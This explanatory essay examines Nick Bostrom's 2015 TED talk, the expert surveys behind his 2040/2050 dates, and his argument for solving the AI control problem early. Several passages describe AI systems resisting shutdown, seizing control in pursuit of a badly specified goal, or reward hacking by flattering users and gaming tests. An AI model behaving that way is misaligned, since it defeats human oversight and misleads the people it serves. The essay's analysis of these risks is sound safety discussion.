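# Nick Bostrom's 2015 TED talk on when human-level AI will arrive and how to control superintelligence

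## What did Bostrom say at TED in 2015, and how widely was it heard?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who studies the long-term future of humanity and the dangers new technology may pose to it. In March 2015 he gave a sixteen-minute talk, "What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?", at the annual TED conference in Vancouver. TED (technology, entertainment and design) sells seats for thousands of dollars and puts the talks online for free. Bostrom told the audience that AI experts he and his colleagues had surveyed gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 or 2050. He argued that researchers should work out how to control a machine far more intelligent than humans before anyone builds one.

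Bostrom used "human-level machine intelligence" to mean AI that can do almost any job at least as well as an adult human. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The two are easy to confuse, and at least one early summary of the talk confused them. The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence acts as its makers intend and does no catastrophic harm.

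When Bostrom spoke at TED in 2015, he was a professor at Oxford, which describes his background as physics, computational neuroscience, mathematical logic and philosophy. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group of mathematicians, philosophers and scientists, from 2005 to 2024, according to World Science Festival's *Nick Bostrom*. His bestselling book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* had come out in 2014. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile for *The New Yorker*, Khatchadourian (2015) judged that the book's contribution lay less in new ideas than in bringing the discipline of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic life.

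MIT News (2015) reported that the conference had the theme "Truth and Dare" and more than 70 speakers. Bostrom spoke in the third session, "Machines That Learn", on 17 March. A programme notice in the Kyiv Post (2015) listed him alongside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the roboticist Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, and the mathematician Jim Simons.

### The talk

Bostrom opened by granting that some people find his subject "science fiction-y", according to the subtitle transcript, Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*. In the essay *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) complained that people bring up novels and films whenever the conversation turns to machine intelligence. On stage, he answered that the present is the strange thing. If the Earth had formed one year ago, he said, the human species would be ten minutes old and the industrial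 era would have begun two seconds ago. The scale is rough. For an Earth about 4.5 billion years old, two seconds represents nearly 290 years, which fits the industrial era well enough, but ten minutes represents some 86,000 years, and most estimates of the age of *Homo sapiens* are at least twice that. The difference doesn't affect his argument. He then showed a graph of world economic output over the last 10,000 years and remarked that he would not want to sit on it.

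Bostrom said technology is the immediate cause of that curve, but he wanted to find the underlying cause. He compared Kanzi, a bonobo who had mastered 200 lexical tokens (symbols that stand for words), with Ed Witten, a physicist who set off what string theorists call the second superstring revolution. Their brains, he said, are basically the same. Witten's is larger and perhaps wired a little differently, but only 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. Bostrom argued that a handful of fairly minor changes must therefore explain how humans went from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. He concluded that any further change to "the substrate of thinking" could have enormous consequences.

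If this argument works, it shows that a small difference in the machinery of thought can make a very large difference in what a species can do. It gives no reason to expect such a change soon, and Bostrom attributed the view that one is near to some of his colleagues.

Bostrom then described how AI had changed. Programmers once wrote knowledge into expert systems by hand. These systems were useful but brittle, and their makers got out only what they had put in. Machine learning replaced this approach with algorithms that learn, often from raw perceptual data. As examples of the resulting breadth, Bostrom said the same system could learn to translate between any pair of languages, or to play any game on the Atari console. But he added that AI in March 2015 was still "nowhere near" a human being's ability to learn and plan across domains, because the cortex had algorithmic tricks that nobody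 yet knew how to match.

Other evidence from that year is consistent with this account. In the same conference session, Li presented one of the first computer vision models that could write a human-like sentence about a photograph it had not seen before, according to a recap by IPG Media Lab (2015). Months later, Khatchadourian observed that AI systems could still barely guide a robot through opening a door.

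In the talk, Bostrom cited a survey in which he and his colleagues asked experts to name the year by which they saw a 50 percent probability of human-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group, meaning that half of each group named its median year or an earlier one. He immediately added that it could happen much later or sooner, and that "the truth is nobody really knows." This part of the talk, including the caveat, lasts under forty seconds.

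Having said what nobody knows, Bostrom moved to what he thought people do know, which is that the physical limits on information processing are far higher in a machine than in biological tissue. His figures, with the ratios they imply, are these:

| | Brain | Computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, single element | A neuron fires perhaps 200 times (200 hertz) | A transistor switches a billion times or more (gigahertz) | About 5 million |
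| Signal speed | At most 100 metres per second along a nerve fibre | Up to the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second | About 3 million |
| Size | Must fit inside a skull | A warehouse or larger | None given |

The comparison in the table supports the claim that nothing in physics suggests intelligence has to stop at the level that fits in a skull. It doesn't show that a computer could think five million times as fast as a person, because a neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, whereas a transistor is a simple switch. Speed alone is also not enough. Transistors already ran at gigahertz rates in 2015, but AI was still nowhere near human breadth because, by Bostrom's account, the tricks were missing. Bostrom compared the potential for greater intelligence to the power of the atom, which lay dormant through human history until 1945. He said scientists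 might awaken the power of AI "in this century", a looser date than either median.

After that, he expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly surpasses human ability because AI systems are improving AI systems. He said AI progress would probably rush straight past the human level, comparing it to a train that "doesn't stop at Humanville Station."

Nearly all of the second half concerns control. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would pursue whatever goal it had, so a badly specified goal could be disastrous, and that people should not count on switching the machine off or keeping it locked up. He proposed value learning, in which an AI uses its intelligence to learn what people value and is built to pursue that. He called himself "fairly optimistic" that this could work. He worried, however, that somebody might solve the hard problem of making superintelligent AI without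 solving the additional problem of making it safe. He wanted as much of the control problem as possible solved in advance, though he conceded that some parts might have to wait until engineers knew the system's design.

### The audience

Some people outside the hall watched Bostrom live. TED (2015) listed a simulcast in Santa Barbara, California, of the conference's first full day. Organisers in Kyiv sold tickets to a broadcast for 100 hryvnias, while attending in person cost $8,500, according to the Kyiv Post. TEDxStockholm (2015) offered free seats for the "Machines That Learn" session.

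The video went online on 27 April 2015, according to a mirror of the talk's YouTube page. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Bostrom advised, announced it the same day with long excerpts on the train, value learning and the danger of solving the problems in the wrong order, but left out the survey. Bostrom's institute, FHI, posted a short notice with a link.

The available figures for the talk's later audience are second-hand. An undated mirror of TED's page for the talk showed 4,632,705 views. In June 2026, the talk's page on Glasp, a service that summarises online videos, showed 2.7 million YouTube views but gave no date for the count. These figures suggest only the order of magnitude. TED's figure may already include YouTube plays, so adding the two could count the same viewing twice.

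Even so, it seems safe to estimate an audience in the low millions, which is respectable for a talk on this subject. Bostrom's 2005 TED talk, *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems*, had 1,046,823 views on TED's own counter by April 2024. TED's most popular talks have drawn far more. The education writer Ken Robinson's talk on schools and creativity had 72.2 million views when The Drift published *What Was the TED Talk?*, more than fifteen times the mirror's figure for Bostrom's 2015 talk.

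The talk reached audiences well outside philosophy and computer science. In March 2016, Aegis Dental Network, a publisher for dentists, shared it with its readers as *What Happens When Our Computers are Smarter Than We Are* (2016). Nanyang Technological University in Singapore included it in a blog's selection of TED talks on AI, and there is a volunteer translation into Canadian French. These are scattered examples and don't measure how often teachers or editors used the talk.

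People who already followed the subject received the talk warmly, with some reservations. In *Bostrom should modify his standard reply*, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum whose members had discussed AI risk for years, accepted his case against locking up a superintelligence but wanted him to add that a perfect lock on one machine would not stop somebody else from releasing another. A second reader found the talk "less polished than TED talks often are" and had a more substantial complaint, that Bostrom gave hardly any sign that people were already working on the problem, so a stranger might take him for an ivory-tower philosopher speculating about something that could matter one day. That complaint seems fair, since Bostrom mentions mathematicians and computer scientists in his first sentence but names no research project after that.

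Others at the conference saw things differently. IPG Media Lab's recap left out Bostrom, and its highlights on the future of AI featured Li and Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. Etzioni argued that "AI won't exterminate us" because intelligence and autonomy are different things.

Much of the attention that Bostrom's ideas received in those years was due to his book *Superintelligence*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller in 2014, before he gave the talk in Vancouver. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, promoted the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, recommended it, as Khatchadourian recounts. Bostrom was also travelling abroad nearly every month to give his warnings in person, including at Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington.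 The effect of the video is therefore hard to separate from that of the book and the lectures.

A view count doesn't show whether people watched the whole talk or thought differently afterwards. The Drift makes this point with another talk from the same 2015 conference, in which Gates warned that the world was unprepared for a pandemic. Millions watched it, and the world was still unprepared when Covid came. Bostrom's talk probably made a modest contribution by bringing the argument to people who would never have read a philosopher's dense book on the subject.

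### How the date changed in retelling

These people learned different things about the date depending on which summary they read. On 26 May 2015, a month after the video's release, the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a short recommendation of the talk. Haas (2015) wrote in that piece, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, that Bostrom "posits we will hit ASI by 2040 or 2050". Bostrom had given those years for human-level machine intelligence, not artificial superintelligence (ASI).

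The sentence also changes even odds to a plain "will" and presents the surveyed experts' median answers as Bostrom's own forecast, although he had just told his audience that nobody knows and, by Khatchadourian's account, seldom makes concrete predictions. The slip from human-level AI to superintelligence is understandable, because Haas goes on to quote the passage about Humanville Station, and if machines pass from one to the other in "a few moments", both arrive at nearly the same date. But that speed was Bostrom's opinion and was not part of the experts' answer about human-level AI.

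Other retellings distorted the figure less. According to Glasp's automatic summary, experts predict human-level AI "between 2040 and 2050", which turns the medians of different groups into a ten-year window and wrongly implies that the experts ruled out 2035 or 2070. TED's own blurb was vaguer, with only the claim that a computer could be as smart as a human being "within this century". Aegis Dental Network reprinted that blurb, so its readers saw neither year unless they watched the video.

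## Where did the dates 2040 and 2050 come from?

Bostrom took the two dates from a questionnaire that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent to four groups of people between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked respondents by what year there would be a 50 percent chance that "high-level machine intelligence" exists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median answer of 2040 for all 170 responses and 2050 for the most-cited AI researchers. Bostrom gave both years in the talk but didn't tell the audience which respondents each came from.

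### The question

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because they thought familiar terms, such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", would associate the questionnaire with particular camps. They also avoided "human-level intelligence", which they considered elusive and likely to put some people off. They asked respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" and to name the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never".

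The definition is imprecise. One expert replied that they couldn't tell what a "typical human" is. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have done better to explain "most", which could mean most existing professions or the professions that most working people have. They also set no limit on the machine's cost or training time. Muehlhauser (2015) offered a more precise version in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for the funder Open Philanthropy. His version requires a machine to match the median worker in 95 percent of the occupations the US government lists, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Without numbers like these, two respondents who agreed completely about the future of AI could still give different years.

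On stage Bostrom changed "most human professions" to "almost any job", which is stricter. A machine that could do only 60 percent of professions would meet the survey's definition but not the talk's. A consistent respondent would have given the same year or a later one for the talk's version, so 2040 and 2050 are, if anything, too early for what Bostrom described at TED. Nobody asked respondents about that version, so we don't know how much too early. Bostrom also dropped the condition about disruption, but that matters less because most listeners probably assumed that a forecast about AI rules out a collapse of science.

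### The four groups

Müller had organised a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI) in Thessaloniki in October 2011, and he and Bostrom wrote to its participants more than a year later. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, describes the participants in its summary, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, as a fairly even mix of philosophers, computer scientists and others, based on the list of speakers. Most participants did no technical work on AI, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy.

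The group labelled AGI attended two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on building artificial general intelligence (AI of roughly human breadth) and one on its impacts and risks. Müller and Bostrom organised the second conference and hosted the first. The vast majority of participants did technical work, and they were committed to pursuing general intelligence directly, while most AI researchers were working on narrower problems.

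EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. TOP100 consists of the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013. They were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

The median dates were these:

| Group | Responses | 10% probability | 50% probability | 90% probability |
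|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The 170 responses came from slightly fewer than 170 people, because several belonged to more than one group and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers once in each. Of the responses, 107 came from people whose home discipline was computer science and 20 from people whose home discipline was philosophy.

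The AI Impacts summary of the survey gives the wrong dates for the TOP100 group. It lists 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the dates for all responses combined. The error makes the most-cited researchers appear to expect HLMI ten years earlier than they did.

Bostrom left out of the talk the 10 and 90 percent dates, which show how much sooner or later than 2040 or 2050 the respondents thought HLMI might come. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2022, seven years after the talk, and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

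### Why 2040 and not 2081

The mean of the 50 percent dates is 2081, four decades later than the median. Respondents could not choose a year before 2012 but could choose one as late as 5000, so any extreme answers were late ones, which raised the mean. Changing a single answer from 2040 to 3000 would have raised the mean by about six years and hardly moved the median. The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical respondent thought, though the mean is still useful as a sign that some respondents expected a very long wait. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread, was 153 years.

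Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of both averages. Only seven respondents (4 percent) ticked "never" for the 50 percent date, too few to shift the median much, but 28 (16.5 percent) ticked it for the 90 percent date. If Müller and Bostrom had counted those 28 answers as later than any date given, the median for the 90 percent date would have been later than 2075. Nearly 18 percent of respondents also said, in a question about research approaches, that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, which is hard to reconcile with only 4 percent ticking "never" for the 50 percent date.

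The choice of groups affected the overall date more than the choice of average did, at least if the median is the right average. The AGI conferences supplied 42 percent of all responses and had the earliest median 50 percent date, 2040. The other groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050, so without the AGI conferences, the median of the remaining 98 responses would have been between 2048 and 2050, and Bostrom would not have reported 2040.

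The overrepresentation of AGI researchers in the survey doesn't necessarily make 2040 wrong. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, suspected that people who work on general intelligence are predisposed to expect it early. His paper *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) put the survey's definition to authors from two broader AI conferences, and their median was 2061. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons for such a bias. Optimists are more likely to choose the field, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. The same page adds that these researchers work closest to the problem and so may know the most about it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, used a separate collection of public predictions to estimate that this kind of selection could shift a median by a few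 decades at most. In Müller and Bostrom's data, the gap between AGI researchers and the other groups is only eight to ten years, so their overrepresentation doesn't explain why respondents expected HLMI this century.

### Were they "some of the world's leading A.I. experts"?

Bostrom's description of the people he surveyed clearly fits the TOP100 group, which gave 29 of the 170 responses, or 17 percent. About two thirds of the responses (115) came from groups recruited through conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Some of those participants may have been distinguished, but they were in the sample because they had attended. Bostrom's sentence is literally true because it includes the words "some of", but it would still have given listeners the wrong idea of who was surveyed.

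For a listener who wanted the view of leading experts, 2050 was the right answer. Muehlhauser considered TOP100 the only sample in the surveys then available that avoided three common faults: too few AI scientists, too many enthusiasts for human-level AI, and no objective rule for choosing participants. The TOP100 researchers weren't more cautious on every measure, since their median date for a 90 percent chance of human-level AI, 2070, is earlier than that of the more philosophical PT-AI group. And 71 of the hundred didn't answer, so even 2050 is an uncertain estimate of what the most-cited researchers believed.

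People who think HLMI is impossible, or a confused idea, may be the least likely to fill in a questionnaire about its arrival. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, refused. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI. The invitation to the TOP100 group can't have reassured such sceptics. Müller and Bostrom urged people to answer "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile, but also announced that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming *Superintelligence*.

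Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether non-response had skewed the dates. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to reply, which three did. The two from TOP100 gave an average date of 2025 for a 50% chance of HLMI, 25 years before their group's median, while the one from PT-AI gave a date decades after that group's median. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, and Muehlhauser counted the two TOP100 replies as weak evidence against it. That evidence is very weak, because 25 of the 28 still did not reply, and people who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire would be among the least likely to do so.

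Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions, and they advised readers to take the numbers with some grains of salt. They also noted that forecasts of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Their own overall median was 27 years ahead in 2013. Muehlhauser suggested that this might happen because, when people have no idea how long a technology will take, anything under ten years feels too soon and anything over fifty feels overconfident, so they pick a date in between.

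Bostrom wrote in his book that he thought the survey's medians gave too little probability to late dates, so the years that many viewers took for his prediction were earlier than his own view would suggest.

### Earlier polls

The oldest comparable poll dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported that 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States had estimated how long it would take to build a computer with intelligence "at adult human level". According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Müller and Bostrom reprint Michie's figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. As AI Impacts observes, this doesn't fit the common belief that early AI researchers all expected to succeed soon.

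The most sceptical answers came from AI@50, a conference that marked the field's fiftieth anniversary at Dartmouth College in 2006. Of 123 people who voted on when machines could simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence", 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years and another 41 percent said never. Only nine expected it within 25 years. This question was much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, because a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of human intelligence. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict.

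Later polls came closer to 2040 and 2050. At an AGI conference in 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 participants about several milestones. The even-odds dates were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge can't tell from a human's) and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom got a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence from 35 people at another conference. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that many of the people polled in 2011 had also been at the 2009 conference. Because several of these polls sampled much the same group, their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

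### Etzioni's challenge

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for significant and sustained contributions to the field. Eighty replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, by Walsh's account. This was a much stronger sample of leading experts than Müller and Bostrom's 29.

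Etzioni asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's description of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None of the fellows chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. In an article for *MIT Technology Review* that September, Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and argued that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

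Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and he objected to being counted among the unworried. The poll had not asked about danger. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, which did, more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave at least a 15 percent chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell added that a catastrophe more than 25 years away can still deserve attention now, as climate change does, and that no argument in Bostrom's book depends on superintelligence being close.

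They were also right that the timing results hardly conflict. The TOP100 group gave even odds of HLMI by 2050, which was 34 years away when Etzioni ran his poll, and he asked about superintelligence, which is harder to reach. Anyone who held the group's view would have chosen "more than 25 years", an option that covers both 2045 and 2500. Walsh, who shared Etzioni's suspicion of the original sample, also found it very difficult to draw conclusions from a question that was so ambiguous and had such broad answers.

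But Dafoe and Russell went too far in calling the two surveys "entirely consistent". A quarter of the fellows said superintelligence would never come, while only 4 percent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said HLMI would never reach a 50 percent chance of existing. Some of that difference may arise because superintelligence is a harder milestone, but some may also arise because the fellows were a better sample. Dafoe and Russell also overstated the data when they suggested that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence "inevitable", since a person can expect something to happen without thinking it inevitable.

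In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but still maintained that claims about the risk of AI need supporting data.

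## Why did he want the control problem solved in advance, and does the argument hold?

Bostrom wanted the control problem solved first because it might be too late to correct a badly chosen goal once a superintelligence existed. His argument supports his modest conclusion that early work on control is worth doing, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely. His claim that AI would pass through the human range in moments is much weaker, and the experts he had surveyed mostly doubted it.

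### The argument

In Amara's transcript of the talk, the argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence is the power to steer the future towards a goal.
2. High intelligence does not guarantee a goal that people would endorse.
3. A superintelligence could foresee attempts to switch it off and plan around them.
4. Building a superintelligence and making it safe are separate challenges, and somebody may meet the first before anyone has met the second.

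Bostrom concluded that "we should work out a solution to the control problem in advance", so that it is ready when needed. He allowed that some parts might have to wait, but said each part solved early improves the odds of a good outcome. He didn't ask anyone to stop building AI in the meantime.

Defining intelligence as steering power emphasizes what a system can bring about. Bostrom said a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, yet the fate of Kanzi and his fellow apes depends more on what humans do than on what they do. Once a superintelligence exists, humans may be in the apes' position.

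The system's goal then matters a great deal, and Bostrom gave two examples of how it could go wrong. An AI with the goal of making people smile does useful or amusing things while it is weak. When it becomes superintelligent, it finds that it can achieve its goal more effectively by taking control of the world and sticking electrodes into people's facial muscles. An AI with the goal of solving a hard mathematical problem turns the planet into a giant computer, and has a reason to act against humans because they might interfere. Bostrom called these "cartoon examples". His general point was that anyone who builds a powerful system to maximise something should make sure the definition of the goal covers everything they care about. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold.

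The examples show that a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal, but not that it probably would. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview from six months before the talk, Bostrom (2014) made the stronger claim that most final goals would lead a sufficiently capable AI to destroy humanity. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, for instance, might eliminate people to prevent them from switching it off, or to use the atoms in their bodies. He may be right about most possible goals, but engineers don't pick one at random. They train a system, look at what it does and change it. The size of the danger depends on how often that process produces a goal that looks right but isn't, which thought experiments can't determine.

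Bostrom said switching the system off might be difficult because people might have come to depend on it, as they depend on the internet, which has no off switch. He also asked why the chimpanzees and the Neanderthals never switched off humanity, since they certainly had reasons. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this. He also doubted that people could keep such a system confined forever. But foresight is dangerous only in a system that is trying to keep running. Bostrom stated this condition in the 2014 interview but left it out of the talk. A superintelligence that accepted correction would not resist being shut down. His argument therefore supports getting the goal right first, but it doesn't prove that every shutdown would fail.

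### Does the argument depend on a date?

The argument doesn't depend on a particular arrival date. Suppose superintelligence becomes possible in T years, learning to control it takes S years of research, and researchers wait D years before they start. Control comes too late whenever D + S is greater than T. If T is 25 and S is 15, researchers can wait ten years, but if T is 85 and S is 100, they are already late, even though superintelligence is much further off. The case for starting early needs only a real chance that superintelligence becomes possible before researchers know how to control it, and in 2015 nobody had a good estimate of either T or S.

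The arrival date still affects how much early work is worthwhile. If superintelligence were certainly three centuries away, most research done now on controlling it would probably concern the wrong kind of machine. In the 2014 interview, Bostrom advised people to spread their probability across a wide range of arrival dates rather than pick one year. Someone who follows that advice can think 2040 is much too early an estimate and still support work on control, because they give some probability to dates earlier than their best guess.

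### From the "village idiot" to Ed Witten

Bostrom said AI would take many years to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee's, and more again to reach that of the "village idiot". It would then surpass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later". If so, people would have almost no time to learn from AI of roughly human ability before they faced far more capable AI.

The experts in his own survey expected a slower passage. Müller and Bostrom asked them to assume that HLMI (in that survey, AI that can do most human professions) existed. They then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. A survey of AI researchers in 2023 asked a similar question, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answers were these:

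| Respondents | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents, 2012–13 | 10% | 75% |
| AGI conference participants, 2012–13 | 15% | 90% |
| Most-cited AI researchers, 2012–13 | 5% | 50% |
| AI authors, 2023 | 10% | 60% |

Bostrom quoted the survey's dates on stage but left out these answers, from which listeners would have learned that his view of the speed was unusual. Even participants in the AGI conferences, the most confident group, gave only a 15 percent chance of a rise that fast.

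The survey question isn't an exact test of his remark, because greatly surpassing every human is harder than slightly surpassing Witten. A respondent could expect AI to overtake Witten quickly and then take decades to greatly surpass everyone. The 2023 survey also defined HLMI much more strictly, as AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked when AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions. Those respondents were estimating from a later starting point, when machines had already overtaken people, and still gave only a 10 percent chance that this would happen within two years.

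Survey respondents were more open to the mechanism behind Bostrom's claim. Grace and colleagues described an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct.

AI has progressed at very different speeds in different fields. Chess programs took thirty years to go from club player to champion. MIT's Mac Hack beat a human in a tournament in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Progress in mathematics was much faster. In 2021 the best language models still got many primary-school word problems wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics,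 as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196*. Five years is very quick for such an advance, although Alpöge's involvement makes the proof an imperfect measure of what AI can do alone.

Neither case settles the matter. Chess programs didn't design their successors, so their slow rise is weak evidence of what happens when AI improves AI. An AI that excels at proofs may still be poor at other work, and Bostrom was talking about general ability. "Moments" looks like an exaggeration, though he was right that the gap between an ordinary person and a genius can be small for a machine.

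The argument for early work still holds if the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades. But a slower transition gives engineers more chances to notice and correct mistakes, so they have less to solve in advance.

### Value learning and how developers train models now

Bostrom thought it would be "beyond hopeless" to specify in a programming language everything people care about. His alternative, value learning, is to build an AI that learns what people value and is motivated to pursue those values or to do what it predicts people would approve of. He added that the AI's values must match ours in situations nobody has met before, as well as in familiar ones where people can easily check its behaviour.

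Current training resembles this in some ways. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, which teaches it much about what people like and condemn. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers they prefer, then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano invented RLHF at OpenAI, according to *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a podcast interview (Patel, 2026). As Bostrom hoped, nobody has to write a list of values in code.

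But RLHF rewards high-scoring answers, and the score is only a stand-in for what people value. A model can learn to flatter its users, or to write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is a mild, real version of the smile example. RLHF also complicates Bostrom's view that safety is an additional challenge on top of capability. It made models both better behaved and more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it. That reason disappears where people can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

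In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that language models had already made an important part of the problem easier than many safety researchers had expected. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could judge which outcomes people would consider good or bad about as well as most people. Barnett suggested developers could use such judgements to specify what they want from a more powerful system. He didn't claim this solved alignment, the wider task of making AI act as people intend.

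The usual reply is that understanding values differs from being motivated by them, as a con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly without wanting to fulfil them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whose views Barnett was criticising, answered that he had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values and had thought the hard part was making it care. Bostrom's proposal contains the same distinction, because he treated motivation as something engineers would have to build.

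Barnett's observation weakens the smile example as a warning about clumsy instructions, since a modern model can recognise that nobody wants electrodes in their face. But it doesn't show what a model will do when its training has rewarded something slightly different from what people want. Good behaviour so far is some evidence about motivation, but people disagree about how much weight it deserves. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice" when future ones may vastly outnumber and outthink humans.

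### Can researchers solve it before they have the system?

Another objection is that engineers learn safety by working on real systems. Researchers in 2015 could not have tested a method on GPT-4, let alone on a superintelligence. The "esoteric" problems Bostrom mentioned, such as the details of an AI's decision theory, have had little to do with how companies train language models. On this view, developers should build a system, find out what goes wrong with it and fix that before building the next.

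Bostrom has since accepted much of this. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) assumes only moderate progress on safety before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is available. The paper leaves AGI undefined because its argument doesn't depend on the exact meaning. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system, because they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He suggests that the fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then several years at roughly the earlier pace. These durations are assumptions that aren't based on measurements.

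The reply to the objection is that trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can see them. By Bostrom's point about unfamiliar situations, a system may behave well in every test its makers can devise but badly once it has powers they could not test. In a simple model of safety testing in his 2026 paper, tests separate "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones but usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from a 20 percent risk.

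It seems best to combine the two approaches. Researchers can't finish the work in advance, but they can prepare tests, methods of oversight and rules for when to stop, so they don't have to invent them during the short period of fastest progress. This is close to Bostrom's position in 2015.

### The state of control in 2026

Nobody has a solution ready. Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better, so he may still put the overall chance of success at half or higher. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. In Patel's summary of Christiano's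 view, better grading and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, and after that the hope is that AIs will find the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion.

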